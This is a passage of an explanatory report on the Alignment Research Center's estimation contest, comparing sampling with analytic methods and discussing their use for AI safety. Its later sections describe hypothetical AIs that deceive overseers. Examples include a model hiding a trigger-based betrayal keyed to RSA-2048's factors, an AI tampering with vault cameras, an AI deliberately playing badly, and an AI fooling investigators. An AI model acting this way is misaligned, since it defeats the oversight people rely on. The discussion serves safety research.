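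In December 2026, Hilton and colleagues reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof-checking language Lean. They do not think it affects the matching sampling principle itself. Even without the counterexample, the property would not have been enough to identify mechanistic estimators, because quasi-Monte Carlo often has it too.

The contest's score cannot distinguish them either, so ARC offered a separate prize for ideas. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the prize goes to the entry whose new mechanistic ideas improved performance the most. ARC is less interested in entries that depend heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or optimized code, although a sampling method can qualify if it is based on an interesting observation about the network's structure.

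### Analytic estimates inside samplers

Some of the best entries combined the two approaches. The best documented score in jamesrahenry's survey is Team Puffi's 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about 7 times better than plain sampling. The team ran the complete Kerdock set through the network and calculated the averages at layer 9 analytically from estimated means, covariances and some higher-order cumulants.

The analytic averages help correct the sampled ones. Suppose a neuron's sampled average at layer 9 is 0.003 higher than its analytic average. If the analytic value is right, the chosen inputs happen to activate this neuron slightly too much, which affects later layers. Team Puffi's entry estimated how such differences at layer 9 change the final averages and subtracted three quarters of the predicted change. The correction reduced the final MSE by 17.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.8% to 26.3%,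 and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

A correction at a deeper layer could remove more of the error, because less of the network remains between that layer and the output. The participant mliston found that a correction at layer 24 would remove 45% of the MSE if the averages there were exactly right. But mliston's actual analytic averages were not accurate enough at depth, so the result got worse as the layer got deeper.

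To save compute, several entrants also ran a small pilot sample, found neurons that never became active, and left them out of the main run. In ely2sh's tests with 1,024 pilot inputs, leaving out neurons that were active only a few times added little error. Raising the cutoff from 8 activations to 16 saved about 7% of the width but roughly doubled the error. Raising it to 64 made the error more than 50 times larger, so neurons that are rarely active can still have a large effect on the average.

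### Purely analytic entries

ARC's third-order method was too expensive for Phase 1. The published leading terms of its FLOP counts give these shares of the contest's budgets:

| Round | Covariance propagation (K = 2) | Factorized, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, 256 × 8 | 1.4% | 55% |
| Phase 1, 256 × 32 | 1.4% | 197% |
| Phase 2, 1,024 × 16 | 5.5% | 405% |

In the warm-up, entrants could run the factorized method with K = 3 with compute left over. In Phase 1 it would have taken about twice the budget, mostly because the compute it needs grows with the square of the depth. Covariance propagation left almost all of the budget unused. Entrants who wanted to use higher-order cumulants had to find a more compact way to store them.

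Team Puffi's second entry did this for fourth-order cumulants, which partly describe how the covariances of different pairs of neurons vary together. It uses a technique from cosmology to describe this variation with at most four patterns instead of n⁴ numbers. jamesrahenry reports that on 30 new networks the entry had 77% less error than ARC's factorized method with K = 3, and 48% less than the version with K = 4, while using about 1/200 of the K = 4 version's compute. The entry's coefficients came from a fit to 160 other networks.

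This is a large improvement on ARC's methods, but the entry scored 1.65 × 10⁻⁶, about 2.6 times worse than plain sampling. In the same tests, its raw error was 7.9 times that of the Kerdock set.

Keenanpepper tried to learn the analytic rules instead. This entry uses a program trained on about 499,000 random networks to pass estimated statistics through the 32 layers, and does no sampling when it makes an estimate. It scored 1.95 × 10⁻⁶, three times worse than plain sampling. Keenanpepper later found that one learned component used 61% of the compute but had almost no effect on the answer. Without it, the score would have been 1.50 × 10⁻⁶, still more than twice that of sampling.

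### The depth at which sampling catches up

The contest fixes the width, the depth and the budget, so its scores do not show which of the three causes the analytic methods to lose. In August, jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic method with plain sampling across five widths and seven depths. In each comparison, sampling used twice as many runs as the network's width, so both methods used about the same number of FLOPs.

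With 12 layers, the analytic method had lower error than sampling at every width. At the Phase 1 size of 256 × 32, the two had about the same error, with a typical ratio of 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38). The depth at which sampling matches the analytic method rises steadily with width.

ARC's conjectured error bound predicts a similar pattern. For covariance propagation, which takes time of order Ln³, it gives an advantage over sampling of about n/L², so the depth at which the methods are equal should grow as the square root of the width. Starting from the measured value at width 256 gives the last column of this table:

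| Width | Depth where sampling catches up, measured | Depth predicted from width 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | below 24 | 16 |
| 128 | about 24 | 23 |
| 256 | about 32 | 32 |
| 512 | 32 to 48 | 45 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more | 64 |

The measured depths are all consistent with the square root but too coarse to confirm it. Jamesrahenry adds that analytic methods with fitted corrections had 5 to 10 times less error relative to sampling, so their crossover should come at a greater depth.

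A tie at 256 × 32 might seem to conflict with the poor contest scores of analytic entries. The reason is that in this comparison sampling used only 512 runs. In the contest it can use 65,000. The analytic method's error stays the same, since it has nothing to do with the extra compute, and even with the lowest multiplier its score is as bad as that of

65,000 × 0.1/512 ≈ 13

times plain sampling. Trim_qewas found the same effect in an entry that blended an analytic estimate with sampling. The best weight for the analytic part shrank as the budget grew, and at 64 times the budget it was zero.

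### Giving an estimator the true means and covariances

To study the possible gain from better analytic methods, two participants gave estimators information that a real entry would not have. At every layer, they replaced the estimated means and covariances with the true ones, which they had measured with very large samples.

According to jamesrahenry, trim_qewas's estimator would then have scored 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, enough for about fifth place at the time. Keenanpepper's version had a raw MSE of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, about 4.7 times better than plain sampling at equal compute. With the lowest multiplier, its score would be 8.1 × 10⁻⁸, so the two tests roughly agree.

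These scores are only slightly better than the 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ that Team Puffi's actual entry achieved. In raw accuracy, they are about as good as plain sampling with 50,000 to 75,000 runs. The remaining error comes from what means and covariances leave out, such as skewness.

When trim_qe was also given each neuron's true third and fourth cumulants, its score improved by a further factor of nearly seven, to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. Tracking higher orders would therefore improve scores substantially if an estimator could do it accurately and with little compute at 32 layers, but none of the documented entries did.

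The tests do not set a strict limit on every method that uses means and covariances. Trim_qewas also supplied only the true variances to an estimator with tuned constants, and the estimator's error became 8.5 times larger. The tuning had made several errors cancel, and correcting one of them meant the rest no longer cancelled. A method with different formulas or constants might therefore do better with the same information.

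### The top of the Phase 1 leaderboard

Until mid-August, no published method could explain the scores of two entries. One scored 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹, about 6,800 times better than plain sampling, and the other scored 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, about 430 times better. Even trim_qewas's test with true third and fourth cumulants scored about five times worse than the weaker of the two.

Jamesrahenry reports that both entries disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the leaderboard at the end of Phase 1, while nearly all the other scores stayed the same. One of the two authors reappeared in the middle of the ranking with a score of 1.34 × 10⁻⁷. Jamesrahenry found no technical explanation for the removed scores. The billing error that mliston disclosed gave an advantage of only about a factor of two.

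The new leader, an entry by ednacob, scored 1.845 × 10⁻⁸, 35 times better than plain sampling. The entry had a raw MSE of 3.63 × 10⁻⁸ and used about half the budget. In August it had no published explanation.

The entry's error was about five times lower than that of the Kerdock set. By kaileh57's theorem, a fixed set of inputs with positive weights can improve on the Kerdock set by only about 0.02%, averaged over very wide networks. If the score is genuine, the entry probably adapts to each network, uses negative weights or does something else that the theorem does not cover.

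One candidate is to give the 129 bases different weights for each network. Andrei_bulzan calculated the average output for each basis and used the true answer to choose the best weights. This removed 96% of the error, or 82% when measured on neurons that weren't used to choose the weights. Removing 82% would make the MSE about 5.5 times lower, close to ednacob's advantage over the Kerdock set. But a real entry can't use the true answer, and the best weights andrei_bulzan could find without it removed only about 1% of the error.

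The match is weak evidence that ednacob found a way to choose the weights. A counting error could also produce a score of this size, and the same leaderboard had just lost its two best entries. A description of the method and the re-run on new networks would be much better evidence.

### Depth, or this particular budget

The errors of mechanistic methods build up quickly with depth, so Phase 1 could be read as showing that these methods fail in deep networks. In Team Puffi's tests, the error of ARC's factorized method grew with depth L as about L^2.7 for K = 3 and L^4.1 for K = 4, close to the L^K that ARC conjectured. Trim_qewas found that about 95% of an analytic estimator's error at each layer was carried forward from the layer before.

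Another reading is that 32 layers of width 256, with a budget of 65,000 forward passes, is an unusually favorable case for sampling. The conjectured advantage of ARC's factorized method, n²/L^(K+1), supports this. Without constants, the formula gives these values for K = 3:

- 256²/8⁴ = 16 in the warm-up
- 256²/32⁴ = 1/16 in Phase 1
- 1,024²/16⁴ = 16 in Phase 2

The formula thus correctly predicts that analytic methods would do well in the warm-up and badly in Phase 1. It does not account for the budget, which also put these methods at a disadvantage in Phase 1. The third-order method used too much compute, and covariance propagation could not benefit from the compute it left unused.

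The measurements support the second reading better. The known mechanistic methods do worse as depth grows relative to width, and in jamesrahenry's grid, sampling catches up later in wider networks. But at 256 × 32, no documented mechanistic method comes close to good sampling at the contest's budget, and the matching sampling principle has no exception for networks of this shape. The factor of 2.6 for Team Puffi's analytic entry could still fit within the constant that the principle allows, though the entry returns the same estimate at any budget and so would fall further behind with a larger one.

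Partly for this reason, AIcrowd made the network wider and shallower for Phase 2. The organizers wanted methods like cumulant propagation to be more competitive, and expected 16 layers to remain a challenge.

An early Phase 2 entry suggests that the change had an effect. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes the entry as a weighted average of two estimates, with 75% of the weight on a version of covariance propagation and 25% on an improved form of sampling. It used 9.3% of the budget, and its result on 100 public networks was 3.04 × 10⁻⁷.

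The weights indicate roughly how accurate the two estimates were relative to each other. If their errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to their mean squared errors, so a blend of 75% analytic and 25% sampling is best when the analytic estimate has a third of the sampling estimate's MSE. The blend's MSE should then be 25% lower than the analytic estimate's. The write-up reports a reduction of 24.85% from its baseline, which fits if the baseline is the analytic estimate.

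So at 1,024 × 16, covariance propagation probably did better than sampling within a tenth of the budget. The entry does not show whether it would still do better at the full budget, since extra compute can reduce the error of sampling but not that of covariance propagation.

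## What a win on random networks does and does not imply

Cumulant propagation beats plain sampling on wide, shallow random networks. ARC wants to estimate how often a particular trained AI system would do something dangerous, which is much harder. Getting from the first to the second takes several steps, and each relies on an assumption that experiments on random networks do not test.

### From random networks to trained ones

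In the Alignment Research Center's analogy with a proof by induction, random networks are the base case, and the inductive step that would extend the method through training is still missing. Without that step, success on random networks proves nothing about trained ones, and it is evidence about them only to the extent that the step is likely to exist.

Training can undermine the reason for ignoring higher-order cumulants. In a network of width n, the third-order cumulant of a neuron's input is a sum of n³ terms, one for each triple of neurons in the previous layer. Random weights give these terms random signs, so the total is only about n^1.5 times the size of a typical term. If all the terms had the same sign, the total would be about n³ times that size, which at width 256 is about 4,000 times larger than the total with random signs. Training will rarely give every term the same sign,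 but it adjusts all the weights together to reduce the loss, so we can no longer assume that the terms cancel.

The simplest trained network ARC has worked on has one very wide hidden layer. Its first-layer weights stay random, and training changes only the second-layer weights, which combine the hidden neurons into a single number f(x). Applying a final activation function to f(x) gives the output.

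Training can make a Gaussian approximation inaccurate. Suppose it makes f(x) almost equal to x₁x₂, the product of two of the Gaussian inputs. This product has mean 0 and variance 1, so a method that treats it as Gaussian predicts an average of 0.40 after a final ReLU. The true average is 1/π, or about 0.32. On the variance-normalized scale, the prediction is only as accurate as an average over about 60 samples, and widening the hidden layer does not help. Tracking the third cumulant does not help either, because it is 0, as it is for a Gaussian. The first cumulant that differs from the Gaussian's is the fourth, which is 6 instead of 0.

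The Alignment Research Center divides this case into two problems. In one, the second-layer weights can be anything, and the estimator receives an explanation of them. In the other, stochastic gradient descent trains them to match a target function, and a fast algorithm has to produce the explanation from a full record of training.

ARC's partial solution stores a polynomial approximation to f in the explanation, but the estimator must still compute an infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. At more moderate widths, it would have to identify the negligible terms and skip them, and in 2025 ARC was still working on how to do this. ARC was also unsure whether the finished method would be faster than sampling in practice, since it would probably be complicated.

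For deeper networks, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training has selected for low loss, plus a random part. The existing methods might handle the random part, while the estimator used an explanation to identify which higher-order terms the structured part had made important. Nobody has yet turned this general idea into an algorithm.

### AlgZoo

In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent neural networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

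ARC's results on three of these networks show how quickly the problem gets harder:

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

The smallest network only has to pick the smaller of two numbers, x₀ and x₁. It has no bias terms, so the difference between its two output scores is a simple linear function, a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. A perfect network would change its answer exactly on the line x₀ = x₁. Near that line, a₀ and a₁ differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which tilts the boundary slightly. The network is wrong only in the two thin slivers between the boundary and the line, which cover a fraction

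1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

of all directions. This closely matches the measured error rate and takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs.

Checking every region stops being practical as the list gets longer, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For the 432-parameter network, it looked for neurons with a recognizable function and found some that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest number excluding a recent one. This was enough to design a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that is right 99% of the time.

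However, the analysis covers only 5 of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons, and most of the others have denser connections. It also uses approximations whose errors ARC has not worked out. ARC says that matching sampling on this network, or on most of the other larger ones in AlgZoo, would be "a major research breakthrough."

Sampling also takes very little compute here. One run of the 432-parameter network takes roughly 6,000 FLOPs, so 10,000 runs take about 6 × 10⁷ FLOPs and estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Covariance propagation uses eight times that much compute on a single random network of width 256 with four hidden layers.

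AlgZoo's networks are narrow and recurrent as well as trained, so results on them don't isolate the effect of training. Cumulant propagation does badly on narrow random networks, and random recurrent networks are an open problem. Testing estimators on a wide feedforward network at successive stages of training would show more clearly how much of the difficulty comes from training.

As of November 2026, ARC's list of posts contained no newer result on matching sampling for a trained network. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

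A commenter replied that they had already done so for the 432-parameter network, using software that computes the network's accuracy exactly from its weights. Their code is private, and ARC has not publicly confirmed the result. As evidence, they reported that their figure and a sampled estimate are both 0.953019. But sampling normally takes more than 100 billion runs to reach that precision. The two figures may instead come from the same sampled inputs. If so, the method only sorts the network's observed errors into categories and does not predict how many there will be.

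### From the average network to a particular one

Sampling lets us estimate its error from the same outputs we average, because they also show how much the outputs vary. This works for any network, trained or untrained.

Cumulant propagation returns an estimate with no error bar. Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 bound its squared error on average over random weights, up to an unspecified constant. To apply that average to one network, we have to assume the network is typical. An average squared error of 10⁻⁴ is compatible with an error of 0.1, ten times the root-mean-square error, on 1% of networks.

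For random networks, it is easy to put an error bar on the method's estimates. We can generate a thousand other networks of the same size, compare the method's estimates for them with estimates from very large samples, and use the observed errors as the error bar. This takes a lot of computation, but only once for each network size.

For a trained network, the natural comparison is with networks trained in the same way from different random seeds. ARC recommends this for AlgZoo, and also suggests adding noise to the weights and measuring the error on the noisy copies, which takes less compute. Neither option works well for a large AI system. Training it many times would cost too much, and noise might remove the rare behavior that the estimate is supposed to detect.

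Sampling gives an upper bound on the probability of failure even when it finds no failures. If 10,000 independent runs produce none, we can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000. A mechanistic estimate of one in 100 million may be far closer to the truth, but without an error bar it cannot rule out a probability of one in 10,000. The two methods work well together because even a modest number of samples can reveal a large mistake in a mechanistic estimate.

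The problem is worse if developers train a network to lower the estimate, as ARC eventually hopes to do. Training then favors weights for which the estimate is too low, so the final network is no longer typical. In *Low Probability Estimation*, David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, warns that such training would be safe only if the estimator were very reliable. The "train and explain" version of ARC's principle accounts for the training process, but its guarantee is still an average over training runs, and a developer may release only one of the resulting models.

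### From accuracy to understanding

A low squared error shows only that an estimate is close to the true value. In the contest, one entry did well by choosing its inputs carefully, and one tuned estimator was accurate partly because its errors happened to cancel.

Partly understanding a network also does not always lead to an accurate estimate. ARC learned enough from the 432-parameter network to build a better one by hand, but still cannot estimate the original's accuracy as efficiently as sampling.

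In ARC's overview of its research, Mike Winer says he wants a mechanistic method to be accurate and also to break a large, possibly deceptive system into simple pieces that cannot "conspire" with one another. A single neuron cannot deceive anyone, but analyzing neurons one at a time would miss deception that arises from how they interact. In many of its methods, ARC therefore writes the estimate as a sum of terms that a well-informed observer would have no reason to think are correlated.

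People may not be able to read the resulting explanation, so its value lies in the predictions it makes possible. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the example of a chess-playing AI that sometimes chooses to play badly. Its predicted chance of winning should fall in those games, but the word "trying" would never appear in the output, and nobody could learn the rules of chess from the explanation.

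Understanding a network in this sense means being able to answer many different questions about it accurately, including questions about unusual situations. A low error on one average is weak evidence of such understanding. The threshold experiment is better evidence, because the same method gave useful estimates for events that would almost never appear in samples drawn with similar compute. The 66,048 inputs in the Kerdock set would probably contain no example of an event with probability one in ten million, however accurately they estimate the mean.

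ARC expected the best methods to be mechanistic because of its own results on wide networks, which it cited when it announced the contest, and the intuition that a guided search should do at least as well as a blind one.

The results on wide networks provide little evidence about deep ones, and sampling did better in the contest's 32-layer round. The intuition about guided search doesn't clearly favor mechanistic methods, since the inputs in the Kerdock set are also chosen very deliberately. ARC's expectation is about the best possible algorithm, so the contest could not refute it, but for deep networks it remains a conjecture with little direct support.

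### From Gaussian inputs to questions about safety

*Low probability estimation in language models* defines its task by a model, a distribution of inputs, and a computable yes-or-no property of the outputs. In the experiments on random networks, the last two are easy to specify, because the inputs are Gaussian and the rare event is that a sum exceeds 3. A question about a real AI system rarely specifies an input distribution or a computable property.

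Wu and colleagues list board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as areas where people can specify both the inputs and the loss exactly. By contrast, developers know the messages people send to a chatbot only through examples. One option is to summarize the examples with low-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues cite 2022 work by Fischer and others, who did this separately for each class of input and trained small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. This shows the approach can work with real data, but the summary discards any pattern in the images that low-order cumulants do not capture.

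A generative model could supply more realistic inputs, but it is also a trained network, so the estimator would have to analyze both networks together.

In Matolcsi's example of what can go wrong, a model behaves catastrophically when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. As with the catastrophe detector's three conditions, multiplying the probabilities works only if the properties are independent. Any correlation between them depends on how people write, so even a perfect analysis of the model's weights might not reveal it.

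According to Matolcsi, ARC answers that the estimator needs only the information the model has learned. If the model has learned about the correlation, that information is somewhere in its weights. Matolcsi accepts this as a reasonable goal, but points out that a model probably hasn't learned how often an odd message will happen to trigger bad behavior. The estimates would then be of little use for predicting ordinary failures.

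According to Winer, ARC's plan also needs a definition of catastrophe, which he calls the most neglected part of the plan. The definition has to be a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, though it may be too slow to use in practice. ARC's proposed catastrophe detector could serve as this function, but if the detector consists of language models, the estimator would have to analyze the model and the detector as one much deeper trained network.

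A commenter on *Returning to ARC* raised a more basic objection. Whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on what they meant, who else it affects and what happens later, and none of this is part of the model's computation. Christiano replied that ARC is starting with precisely defined computations and will later extend the work to things people can observe. For example, one could ask how likely an incident is to look "horribly wrong" to people who investigate it. This would not catch an AI that could also fool the investigators. Christiano has some ideas for defining hidden facts through the patterns they cause, but says these ideas are far from complete.

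### Other objections and ARC's replies

Matolcsi's posts are part of a 2025 series on obstacles in ARC's research. ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand the objections. It came out before most of ARC's work on competing with sampling.

Matolcsi's greatest concern is what he calls empirical regularities. A language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because of facts about American politics, which no one could derive from the weights. An explanation must therefore take some facts about the world as given. But if it can also take "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, it will fail to reveal the kind of deception that ARC wants to detect.

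Christiano has since replied that ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a computation, and to take only facts about the data as given. ARC would choose the simplest facts from which the model's behavior follows. "This model always behaves well" would be a poor choice because that statement is about as complicated as the model itself. This rule is clearer than what ARC had before, but ARC has not yet tested it and plans to do so only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

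Some triggers are almost impossible to include in a test distribution. Matolcsi's example, which comes from Christiano, is an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Any distribution that people could write down in advance would give the correct factors a negligible probability, so training would hardly affect the AI's plan. To address this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to allow distributions that no one can efficiently sample from. An estimator might then account for what the AI would do with the correct factors without anyone having to find them, but ARC has not shown how to do this.

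Matolcsi also doubts that anyone could answer some simple-sounding questions about rare events. For example, he asks how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from a dictionary, to write a response of at least 100 words that ends with "I want to kill you". ChatGPT could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that estimating their total probability seems hopeless. ARC again usually replied that the estimate needs to be only as good as the model's own knowledge, but Matolcsi never found a clear meaning for this.

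The matching sampling principle sets a clearer standard, but if the event is rare enough, always answering 0 would meet it. To get a useful answer, ARC would need its stronger claim to be true, namely that mechanistic methods can match even the best specialized samplers.

Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), another part of the series, describes a different use of explanations. In its example, an AI guards a diamond while cameras watch the vault. ARC would first explain why the cameras normally show the diamond, then flag any case in which they show it for a different reason, such as the AI tampering with them. But a new reason can also be harmless. If thieves attack with nanobots and the AI uses its own to stop them, the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in training. And an AI that is secretly seeking power may have the same reason for behaving well in training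 as for its eventual betrayal.

ARC proposes to recognize tampering by asking what the cameras would show if the AI had carried out only some of its actions. Half-finished tampering might leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault, while a half-finished honest defense usually would not. Matolcsi replies that this fails if the thief is also tampering with the cameras, because an AI that defended only half the cameras would leave the same mismatch. ARC had no solution to this. Winer concedes that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a precise conjecture, and says work on it is mostly on hold while ARC works on explaining why models achieve a low loss.

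Matolcsi also objected that ARC had little evidence that its methods worked. At the time, ARC's main experimental result on rare events was the comparison on small transformers, in which importance sampling beat its method. The results on wide random networks answer much of this objection, but not all of it, because the rare-event test did not include importance sampling and the networks were untrained.

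In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He describes the plan as two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, is very likely right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
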